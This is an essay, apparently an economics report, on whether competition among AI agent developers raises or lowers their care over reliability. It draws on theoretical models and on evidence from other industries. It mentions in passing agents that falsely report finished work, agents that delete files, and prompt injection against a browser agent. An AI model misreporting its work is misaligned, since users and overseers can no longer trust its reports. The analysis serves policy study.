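| Similarity of products (g) | Gain to the firm | Gain to the industry | Gain to industry and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
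| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

At g = 0.9 the firm gains 0.43, but 0.19 of that comes at the expense of its rival, which loses sales to a competitor with lower costs. The firm ignores its rival's loss when it decides how much to train. If β is 1, each firm trains about 35% more than would maximise the industry's profit at g = 0.9, compared with 5% more at g = 0.2. Two firms that could agree on a level of safety would therefore choose a lower one than they choose separately.

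Rivalry raises investment relative to the level that would be best for the industry, but not in absolute terms. A firm's own gain from investing is slightly smaller when products are more similar (g = 0.9) than when they are less similar (g = 0.2), because each firm sells less and so benefits less from a saving on every sale. The industry's gain falls much further.

The last column includes the benefit to customers, and by that standard both pairs of firms train too little. The shortfall is smaller when the products are similar. The firm's gain is 93% of the combined gain at g = 0.9, compared with 69% at g = 0.2.

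Under Tsoy's formulas, adding firms can raise the industry's total spending on reliability while making each product less reliable. With g still at 0.9, a firm's gain is 0.27 when there are five firms, compared with 0.43 when there are two. If β is 1 and the provider does little training, each of the five firms trains about 21% less, but together they spend about twice as much as the two did. Much of that spending is duplicated effort, since each firm trains only its own version.

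The five firms also train more than would be best for the industry and its customers, whose combined gain is only 0.21. Some of their spending merely moves sales from one firm to another. This calculation leaves out any customer harm that firms do not pay for, so it may understate how much training is worthwhile.

### The company that supplies the model

Safety training by the provider improves every firm's product at once, but the provider may do too little of it because it earns a return only through its fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what the firms save. Suppose a round of training would cost the provider $6 million and save the firms $10 million. If the provider could recover only half of that saving, it would lose $1 million, so it would not do the training. The firms would be better off paying it $7 million between them, but each negotiates separately, after the provider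 has decided how much to train.

The provider's training can also replace the firms' own. In Tsoy's model, n examples from the provider are worth n^ρ of a firm's own, because general data fit the firm's task less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's, and the firm cuts its own training by 100 examples. Its customers get a safer product only if the provider's examples are worth more than all the training the firm would have done alone.

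When Tsoy considers several competing providers, the firms can threaten to switch, which lowers the fees but doesn't change anyone's level of training. Tsoy's model therefore gives no reason to expect that competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to supply other businesses makes their AI models more reliable. But these companies also sell agents directly to users, and in that market they are more like the competing travel agencies.

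Several assumptions limit how far the result applies to agents. Tsoy studies lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training, and excludes catastrophes. The firms are alike, and the AI gives them only a small cost advantage, so none can use it to drive the others out of business. These assumptions may not fit the turbulent market for agents. The firms also choose how much to train but not when to launch, so the analysis cannot establish whether they would do the extra training before or after release.

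### When customers can discipline a seller

In Tsoy's model, firms invest in safety because accidents cost them money. How much an accident costs an agent developer depends on whether customers notice the failure, know whom to blame, and can leave or claim damages.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, reviews economic research on these conditions. In the theoretical models it covers, sellers' care tends to fall further below the efficient level when customers can see less of a product's safety. At the efficient level, another dollar of precaution would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Customers quickly notice when an agent fails to book a flight, but they may never notice a wrong figure in a spreadsheet that the agent says it has checked.

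Customers also have to trace the failure to the right company. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, the customer blames the agency. The agency may not know whether the fault lay in the model, in the software around it or in its own instructions. For this reason, Tsoy assumes that the provider's reputation does not suffer directly. A developer that sells its own agent under its own name has less opportunity to shift the blame to another company.

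Even when customers see a failure and blame the right company, losing them may not hurt the company much. Suppose a developer can save $1 million by skipping some tests, but expects to lose 10,000 customers when the resulting failures become known. If each customer would have brought in $200 of future profit, the developer loses $2 million and does better to run the tests. If rivals with similar products have pushed that profit down to $50, the developer loses only $500,000 and does better to skip them.

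This is one reason reputation can become a weaker incentive as competition grows. Trout reports that reputation does less to encourage care in models with more firms or more similar products. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, likewise find that a firm gains less from keeping a good reputation when its product is more like its rivals'. These results are theoretical, and they qualify Tsoy's result, in which the cost of an accident per sale stays the same however many firms compete. If customers' trust is worth less in a crowded market, b falls and so does training.

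A crowded market can also discourage spending on safety when much of the cost comes before the first sale. A $1 million test that prevents $20 of losses per customer is worth running for a company with 100,000 customers, because it saves $2 million. If five companies share those customers equally, the test saves each one only $400,000, so none of them runs it. They could pay for it jointly, but each would prefer to let the others pay if it could use the results anyway.

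### Liability and insurance

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can support reputation as well as replace it. When customers punish a careless seller by leaving, they lose a product they may have found useful, and the seller loses business. Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2010), in *Product Liability versus Reputation*, argue that liability reduces these losses. If a court makes a developer pay for deleted files, for example, the developer has a reason to be careful even if fewer customers leave.

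Full compensation for every failure could also make users careless. Chen and Hua find that partial liability, together with concern for reputation, can motivate firms to invest in safety, and that higher liability may weaken customers' incentive to take care. A user who expects a refund for any mistake has less reason to keep backups or read what an agent is about to send.

It may not matter much whether the law holds the provider or the firm responsible. In an extension of Tsoy's model, dividing an existing liability between them leaves training unchanged, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding a new liability usually increases training, but it can reduce training if training cannot prevent most of the accidents, since the firms then become less profitable and have less to gain from each improvement.

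Insurance can strengthen or weaken developers' incentive to be careful. An insurer that charges more for unreliable agents makes developers pay for the risk even in years without an accident. An insurer can also vouch for a product, and customers have some reason to believe the insurer because it loses money if it is wrong. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But an insured developer no longer bears the full cost of its failures. If the insurer cannot tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one, it charges both developers the same and gives neither a reason to improve.

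Trout writes that in late 2025 insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen by then, such as invented facts. Few of those policies mentioned AI, so their prices probably did not reflect how reliable a particular agent was. Some insurers had begun to exclude AI failures, which would leave more of the cost with developers.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Still, the review concludes that insurers can do little to improve safety where customers already push sellers to be careful. It recommends compulsory insurance mainly for rare catastrophes that harm third parties.

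### Why rare catastrophes are different

Trout expects competition to do more to prevent ordinary accidents than catastrophes, because an agent that makes fewer everyday mistakes is a better product and sells more.

A developer that halves the chance of a rare catastrophe gets no comparable reward. If the yearly chance falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, both the safer developer and its rival will most likely go ten years without a disaster, so customers cannot tell them apart by experience. The safer developer has paid for the precaution, while its rival may have spent the same money on new features.

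The need to survive can make this worse. In Trout's model, a company's level of care depends on what it thinks is most likely to bankrupt it. The company may take more care than is efficient if the main danger is a large claim for damages, but it takes less if the main danger is poor profits. A start-up that loses money and depends on investors probably worries more about falling behind its rivals this year than about a lawsuit over an unlikely disaster.

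Trout cites a survey of machine-learning experts as evidence that developers neglect catastrophes in particular. About 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question also gave biased AI as an example of a safety problem, that total stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". This is weak evidence because respondents may have reacted to the word "biased" for other reasons, and their opinions do not show what companies spend.

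### Selling first and repairing later

Competition could also change the timing of developers' spending on reliability. A software company that has fixed a fault can send the fix, or patch, to every customer at almost no extra cost. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models how this affects the release date.

A seller with more customers has more reason to repair a fault, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fault costs the seller $2 per customer in refunds and lost goodwill, and engineers can repair it for $500,000. The fault costs a seller with 100,000 customers $200,000 and a seller with 10 million customers $20 million, so only the larger seller repairs it. The larger seller also has more to gain from an early launch. If each month on the market brings in $1 of profit per customer, a month's delay costs the smaller seller $100,000 and the larger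 one $10 million.

A carmaker is in a different position because it has to replace a faulty part in every car. If the part costs $50, a recall costs $5 million for 100,000 cars and $500 million for 10 million cars. The repair cost grows as fast as the harm it prevents, so a bigger market does not make selling first and repairing later more attractive.

In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software company without competitors launches later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, possibly because a monopolist does not count all the benefit customers would get from having the product sooner. An early launch with known faults can therefore be good for customers overall, if the faults are tolerable and the company repairs them.

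The 2003 version also covers two competing companies. The company whose product customers value more always launches earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs, but it spends more on repairs after release. Its total spending on reliability could be higher or lower than a monopolist's, because it may test less before launch.

Most agents run on the developer's own computers, which makes patching even easier because customers do not have to install anything. Hosting the agent also means that the developer bears more of the cost of defects. Still, *Patching the Cloud* (2015), which studies hosted software in general, finds that the seller does best to launch earlier, with more defects, and to repair a smaller share of them than a seller whose customers run the software themselves. Making developers pay more when agents fail may therefore not be enough to make them wait.

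Users also help find the faults. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, model a product whose testers find a fixed share of the remaining bugs in each period before launch. After launch, users find the bugs instead, and the share they find in each period grows with the number of users. Suppose a product starts with 1,000 undiscovered bugs. After ten weeks, about 600 are left if testers find 5% of the remainder each week, compared with about 28 if users find 30%.

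But users suffer from the bugs while finding them. In the model, the seller loses goodwill at a rate proportional to the number of bugs times the number of users. A bug that surfaces among 1,000 users does a thousandth of the damage it would do among a million. A company that expects people to adopt its product quickly may therefore do better to delay the release or start with a small group.

This method of finding faults works only when somebody notices the failure. A program that crashes can send a report automatically, and around 2010 the browser maker Mozilla was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day. An agent that wrongly says it has finished a task does not trigger such a report, and its user may not notice the error. Faults of this kind could therefore persist long after launch, even with millions of users.

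### Failures that a patch cannot undo

A patch can stop a failure from happening again, but it doesn't undo harm already done. For some failures this hardly matters. If an agent formats a report badly, the user can rerun the task with the patched agent and get a good one. Deleted files can be recovered if a backup exists, as one did in the Replit case. But a patch can't undo a data leak or reverse a decision a user has already made on bad advice, and money sent to a thief often can't be recovered.

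Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and sends a private file to the wrong person once in every 50,000 tasks, or 20 times a day. If the developer takes 30 days to find and fix the fault, 600 files will have leaked. With ten times as many customers, 6,000 will have leaked in the same period, although the repair costs no more.

Irreversible failures undermine the economic case for selling an agent first and fixing it later. That case depends on the cost of a repair staying the same as sales grow, whereas the harm from leaked files grows with every customer, like the cost of a car recall. A large market is then a reason to test for longer, but the developer will do so only if it bears enough of the harm, through lost customers or damages.

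Repairing an agent is also less certain than repairing ordinary software. An engineer can often correct a line of code and check the result, but retraining a model changes its behaviour on many tasks at once and may introduce new faults. Some weaknesses return in a new form, as Perplexity found when its repairs to the Comet browser did not fully stop prompt injection.

Limiting an agent's permissions, as OpenAI first did with the Atlas agent, prevents some of the permanent harm. If an agent can draft e-mails but not send them, its user can correct its mistakes, though customers may prefer a rival's agent that already sends e-mails by itself.

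The table applies these arguments to five kinds of failure. The predictions come from theory and assume that no regulator sets a minimum standard.

| Failure | Who bears it | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? | Predicted effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent abandons a task or produces an unusable file | Customer | Customer, at once | Yes | Earlier release, but more spending on repairs |
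| Agent claims to have done work it has not done | Customer | Often nobody until later | Sometimes | Little extra spending unless someone publishes comparable test results |
| Agent deletes files or leaks a customer's data | Customer | Customer, if the loss comes to light | Often not | More spending if customers can leave or sue, but early users may suffer permanent losses |
| Agent sends strangers unwanted or false messages | Outsiders | Outsiders, who may not know which company to blame | Rarely | Less spending unless the developer is liable |
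| Rare failure that shuts down a vital service | Customers and outsiders | Nobody until it happens | No | Less spending, as in the race models |

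## Measured effects of competition in experiments and other industries

Nobody can observe how an AI developer would behave without its rivals, but researchers have measured how competition affects care in experiments and in other industries. The results are mixed. Software companies with competitors repaired security flaws faster, and airlines were more punctual on routes with more competition. But biologists racing to publish did poorer work, and vehicle inspectors who faced competitors were more likely to pass polluting cars.

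### A simulated AI race

In the online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it.

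Unsafe choices made a winner more likely to suffer a setback and lose all earnings. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, choosing Unsafe even once can be very profitable. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each player earns 59 units if both always choose Safe. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7.

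Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe equally often. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the paper's test statistics and discussion support this one.)

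The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the preregistered statistical model, which gives each group of players its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect some groups choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, rather than players reacting to each other.

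The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without them). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimated effect of a lead was reversed. A simpler analysis also linked being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play, perhaps because people who often chose Unsafe tended to get ahead.

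Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. A setback also harmed only the player who had chosen Unsafe, so the experiment left out harm to strangers and the loss of customers, which have opposite effects on how careful a real developer is.

### Telling scientists that they have a rival

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, ran an experiment that varied competition. They surveyed structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and asked them to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Some, chosen at random, read that another team was very unlikely to be working on a similar project (less than a 10% chance), and others read that another team very probably was (more than 90%).

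Among the 309 biologists who completed the survey, those with a likely rival expected to take 11 months to finish and submit the work, compared with 17 months for those without one.

But they planned nearly the same checks. Hill and Stein listed six, including repeating the key experiments and proofreading the manuscript, and gave one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "maybe". A likely rival lowered the average score by 3.4%. It lowered scores by 5% to 10% for the most substantial checks, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones.

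A schedule that is a third shorter may therefore involve only slightly fewer checks. The same could be true of AI developers' shorter testing windows. But a scientist in a hurry might do each check less thoroughly, and a question answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" would not measure that.

Hill and Stein sent the same questions to researchers in other sciences, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 complete responses in all. Competition shortened the planned schedule in every field. It lowered the score for checks in 10 of the 11 groups, and the drop was significant in 9.

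Random assignment makes competition the likely cause of these differences. But the projects were imaginary, respondents may not have wanted to admit that they would skip a check, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists contacted completed the survey.

### Races to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein also studied real projects, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the structures they have worked out. The archive scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experimental data can show. These scores let researchers compare the quality of finished work without relying on opinion, which is rarely possible.

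Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each of 20,434 protein structures, using facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Promising structures (those near the top of this ranking) were about 60% more likely than unpromising ones to be in a close race between teams. Scientists also finished the promising structures sooner, and their work on them was of lower quality.

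Promising proteins might simply be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein made a second comparison, with structural-genomics groups. These groups receive public money to cover as many proteins as possible and care less about being first. Only 19% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83% of other scientists'. If promising proteins are harder, they should be harder for these groups too, so any larger drop in quality among other scientists is probably due to competition.

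A third comparison used human proteins, which attract more races than similar proteins from other species because of their medical uses.

| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins | About two and a half months | 0.7 |
| The same, minus the pattern in structural-genomics groups | More than four months | 0.4 |
| Human and other proteins | About two months | 0.2 |

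All three estimates agree in direction, and the second is the most convincing. It may be too low, because the structural-genomics groups sometimes publish and so may feel some competition. If quality follows a bell curve, a loss of 0.4 standard deviations would move an average structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th.

The most direct comparison gives less support. Scientists finished structures that turned out to be in a race about five months sooner than other structures, but the quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the competition they fear, which the races visible in the archive measure poorly. Their survey makes this plausible. Biologists guessed that even a project bound for a medium-impact journal had a 57% chance of facing a competing team, while the archive shows close races for less than a tenth of structures. These two figures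 don't measure quite the same thing. A rumour of a rival's launch could similarly hurry an AI developer even if the rival is months behind.

People can hurry to be first even when the reward is not huge. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that races to publish first are not winner-take-all, and the paper's 2025 version reports that teams beaten to publication get 21% fewer citations. Agent developers are in a broadly similar position.

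### What it cost to repair rushed work

Other scientists later worked out many of the rushed structures again, which closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually requires growing new crystals and running a new experiment.

Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could produce a good structure in a year but publishes a rough one after six months. A second biologist then has to start almost from scratch and work for a full year to produce the good version, so it takes 18 months instead of 12. At an estimated $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein calculate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse.

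Competition in this field therefore lowered the quality of the first version and raised total spending on quality. If competing AI developers spent more in total on reliability, that would not prove that customers were better off, because some of the money might pay for work that would have been cheaper to do before launch.

How far this applies to agents depends on the kind of repair. A developer that limits an agent's permissions can build on the existing product, so a late repair may take little more work than an early one. Retraining the model is more like growing a new protein crystal, because testers must repeat tests that the old version passed. The incentives also differ. A scientist who has published first has little reason to return to the same protein, whereas an AI developer can lose customers if it leaves a fault in place.

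Rushing can also spoil work that is hard to repeat. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some volunteers accidentally received half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure. Fully correcting the mistake would have required recruiting new volunteers and starting again. The pandemic would have put the company under pressure even without competitors, so the case is more evidence about the effects of haste than about those of competition.

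### Faster security patches

Software products from two companies sometimes contain the same security flaw, often because they share code. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) uses such cases to measure how competition affects how quickly companies release patches.

Two kinds of pressure made software companies patch security flaws sooner. Customers can compare a slow company with a rival that sells a similar product, and this made companies release patches 52 days sooner on average. Any other company with the same flaw, even one in a different market, can reveal it to attackers by releasing a patch first, and that threat made companies about 24 days faster. Companies with larger sales were also faster, by about two and a half days for every 10% of extra sales, as one would expect if a repair costs the same however many customers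 benefit.

The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), also found both effects. Its evidence comes from differences in how many companies shared each flaw. This approach is reasonable, but a flaw that affects many products may also be more serious or get more press coverage, and companies might fix it faster for those reasons.

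Public information seems to matter as well. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used records from two organisations that track security flaws and found that companies repaired flaws faster after public disclosure.

The market for web browsers, which are free, does not fit this pattern. Between 2009 and 2018, browser makers released security patches faster when the market was more concentrated, although this benefit weakened when one company became very dominant. Browser makers earn money from advertising, so they may gain more from a large, loyal audience than from being slightly safer than their rivals.

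The evidence from browser agents is also mixed. LayerX reported a flaw in six of them, and only OpenAI successfully fixed it. Perhaps few customers were comparing the agents.

Faster patches are good evidence that competition can increase care after launch, but they don't show how many flaws a product had when it went on sale. An agent developer that patches quickly may also have launched early with more bugs, as the model in *Sell First, Fix Later* suggests.

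### Delayed flights

*Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Mazzeo, 2003) used government data on U.S. flights in 2000 and found that delays were worse on routes with less competition. *Reductions in Competition Increase Airline Flight Delays and Cancellations*, a 2014 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reached the same conclusion.

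Comparisons between routes can mislead, because a route with one airline may differ from a route with several in its airports, weather or schedules. The think tank ITIF (2025) accepts that airline service has worsened but denies that mergers are the reason.

Competition's effect on punctuality may depend as much on what airlines compete on as on how hard they compete. In *The Effect of the Internet on On-Time Performance in the Airline Industry*, Ater and Orlov (2010) studied American flights from 1997 to 2007, as ticket sales moved online. Flights were substantially less punctual when their passengers came from areas with more internet access, and the difference was larger on competitive routes.

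Ater and Orlov (2012) suggest that the ranking of flights changed when sales moved online. Travel agents' screens had listed the shortest flights first, which gave airlines a reason to schedule short flight times. Online, in their account, price became the main basis of competition. Scheduled flight times then grew longer, but delays still increased.

AI benchmarks that reward guessing can have a similar effect. If buyers choose agents mainly by price and capability scores, stronger competition could make agents less reliable, even though every buyer would prefer a reliable one.

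### Vehicle inspectors with competitors

Many governments let private firms test whether cars pollute too much or have dangerous faults. Drivers choose the firm, and they usually want their car to pass even if it should fail.

Chile provides unusually good evidence of how competition affects such a market. The government decides how many firms may operate in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Between 2013 and 2024, it added competitors in 13 areas. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare results for the same vehicle, and at the same firm, before and after a competitor arrived.

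A new competitor raised the share of vehicles that passed the whole inspection at the existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the pollution test alone rose from about 90% to 95%, which roughly halved the failure rate. Some of the increase came at least six months before the competitor opened. Existing firms knew about the competitor around a year ahead, and Barahona and colleagues think these firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

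Air pollution near these firms rose by about 20%, so better cars would not explain the change. The increase fits the inspection records, though its exact size may deserve some caution. Traffic is only one source of the fine particles measured, so 20% is a very large effect for one extra inspection firm.

Firms also passed more cars on the safety test, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers learn about a fault even when the inspector passes the car, and then repair it later or drive more carefully. Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Still, one would expect this contrast if customers protect themselves from dangers they know about but do little about harm to other people.

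The largest change came when a second firm entered an area that had only one, and further competitors made little difference. This helps explain why *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports a much smaller effect across 28 million pollution tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points from an average of 93%, so about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms compete.

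Researchers who study AI companies could make the same mistake. Several strong developers already sell agents, so comparing a market of four developers with a market of five might show no effect of competition, even if all of these developers are much less careful than a developer with no competitors would be.

The New York study provides good evidence about why inspectors become lenient. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and stations earn far more from repairs and servicing than from tests. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones, perhaps because they had few regular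 customers.

Where only two firms operated, both had good reasons to stay honest. They shared a fixed number of cars, so if both became lenient, neither would gain and both would risk losing their licences. In the model of Barahona and colleagues, two firms can remain honest or remain lenient, but the firms in Chile ended up lenient. This is a discouraging precedent for expecting two AI developers to hold back without a formal agreement, although they would fear a catastrophe more than an inspector fears losing a licence.

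Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more emissions cheating by carmakers where competition was fiercer, measured by market shares and by how many similar cars a buyer could choose. But cooperation between rivals can also reduce care. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of their diesel cars' tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid, which left customers more luggage space but let the cars pollute more.

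### Which markets are most like the market for agents

The table compares the four industries on the conditions that seem to explain their different results.

| Industry | Measured effect of competition | Could customers judge quality? | Did customers want more care? | Was there a reward for finishing first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patches | Faster repairs | Yes, once a flaw was public | Yes | Some, since slow companies looked worse |
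| Air travel | Fewer delays | Yes, but mostly after buying | Yes | No |
| Protein structures | Faster, poorer work | Yes, if they were specialists | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicle inspections | More cars passed that should have failed | Yes, they saw whether the car passed | No | No |

Four industries are too few to establish which condition matters most, and they differ in other ways. But the protein research suggests that public information alone may not be enough to prevent rushed work. Anyone can look up a structure's quality scores, but scientists still rushed because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Publishing reliability scores for agents might have a similarly limited effect if customers choose the first agent that can do a new kind of job and then stay with it.

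Agents' failures at everyday tasks are most like late flights, so competition should help reduce these failures if customers can compare agents before they buy. It should help less with false reports that work is finished, which customers may never discover.

Some users want an agent to behave in ways that harm other people, just as drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests even if they pollute. A salesperson may prefer an agent that sends 10,000 unwanted e-mails to one that refuses to send more than 100. Someone buying concert tickets may prefer an agent that ignores a website's purchase limit. A developer that adds restrictions could lose these customers to a more permissive rival, and publishing accurate information about each agent would only help them find that rival. The comparison with emissions tests is weaker when carelessness also endangers the user. For example, an agent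 that never asks permission is convenient, but it may delete the user's own files.

The inspection studies may be even more relevant to the organisations that test AI. An AI developer choosing its own outside evaluator, like a driver choosing an inspection station, would usually prefer a favourable report. If many evaluators competed for developers' business, a strict one could lose work to a lenient one. None of these studies shows that AI evaluators are lenient today, and evaluators that depend on a reputation for independence have a strong reason not to be.

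Barahona and colleagues recommend that firms compete for a contract to be the only vehicle inspector in an area, as happens in Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Where that is politically impossible, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and discouraging drivers from switching. A government could similarly assign evaluators to AI developers instead of letting developers choose.

Inspections may take longer when only one firm does them. Vehicle inspections in Chile took 26% less time after a competitor entered the market, though some of that may reflect less thorough work. Going back to one firm would cost drivers only about $3 per inspection, even if all the time saved was a real improvement. An AI developer waiting for an assigned evaluator could lose far more, because each extra week might give a rival time to launch first.
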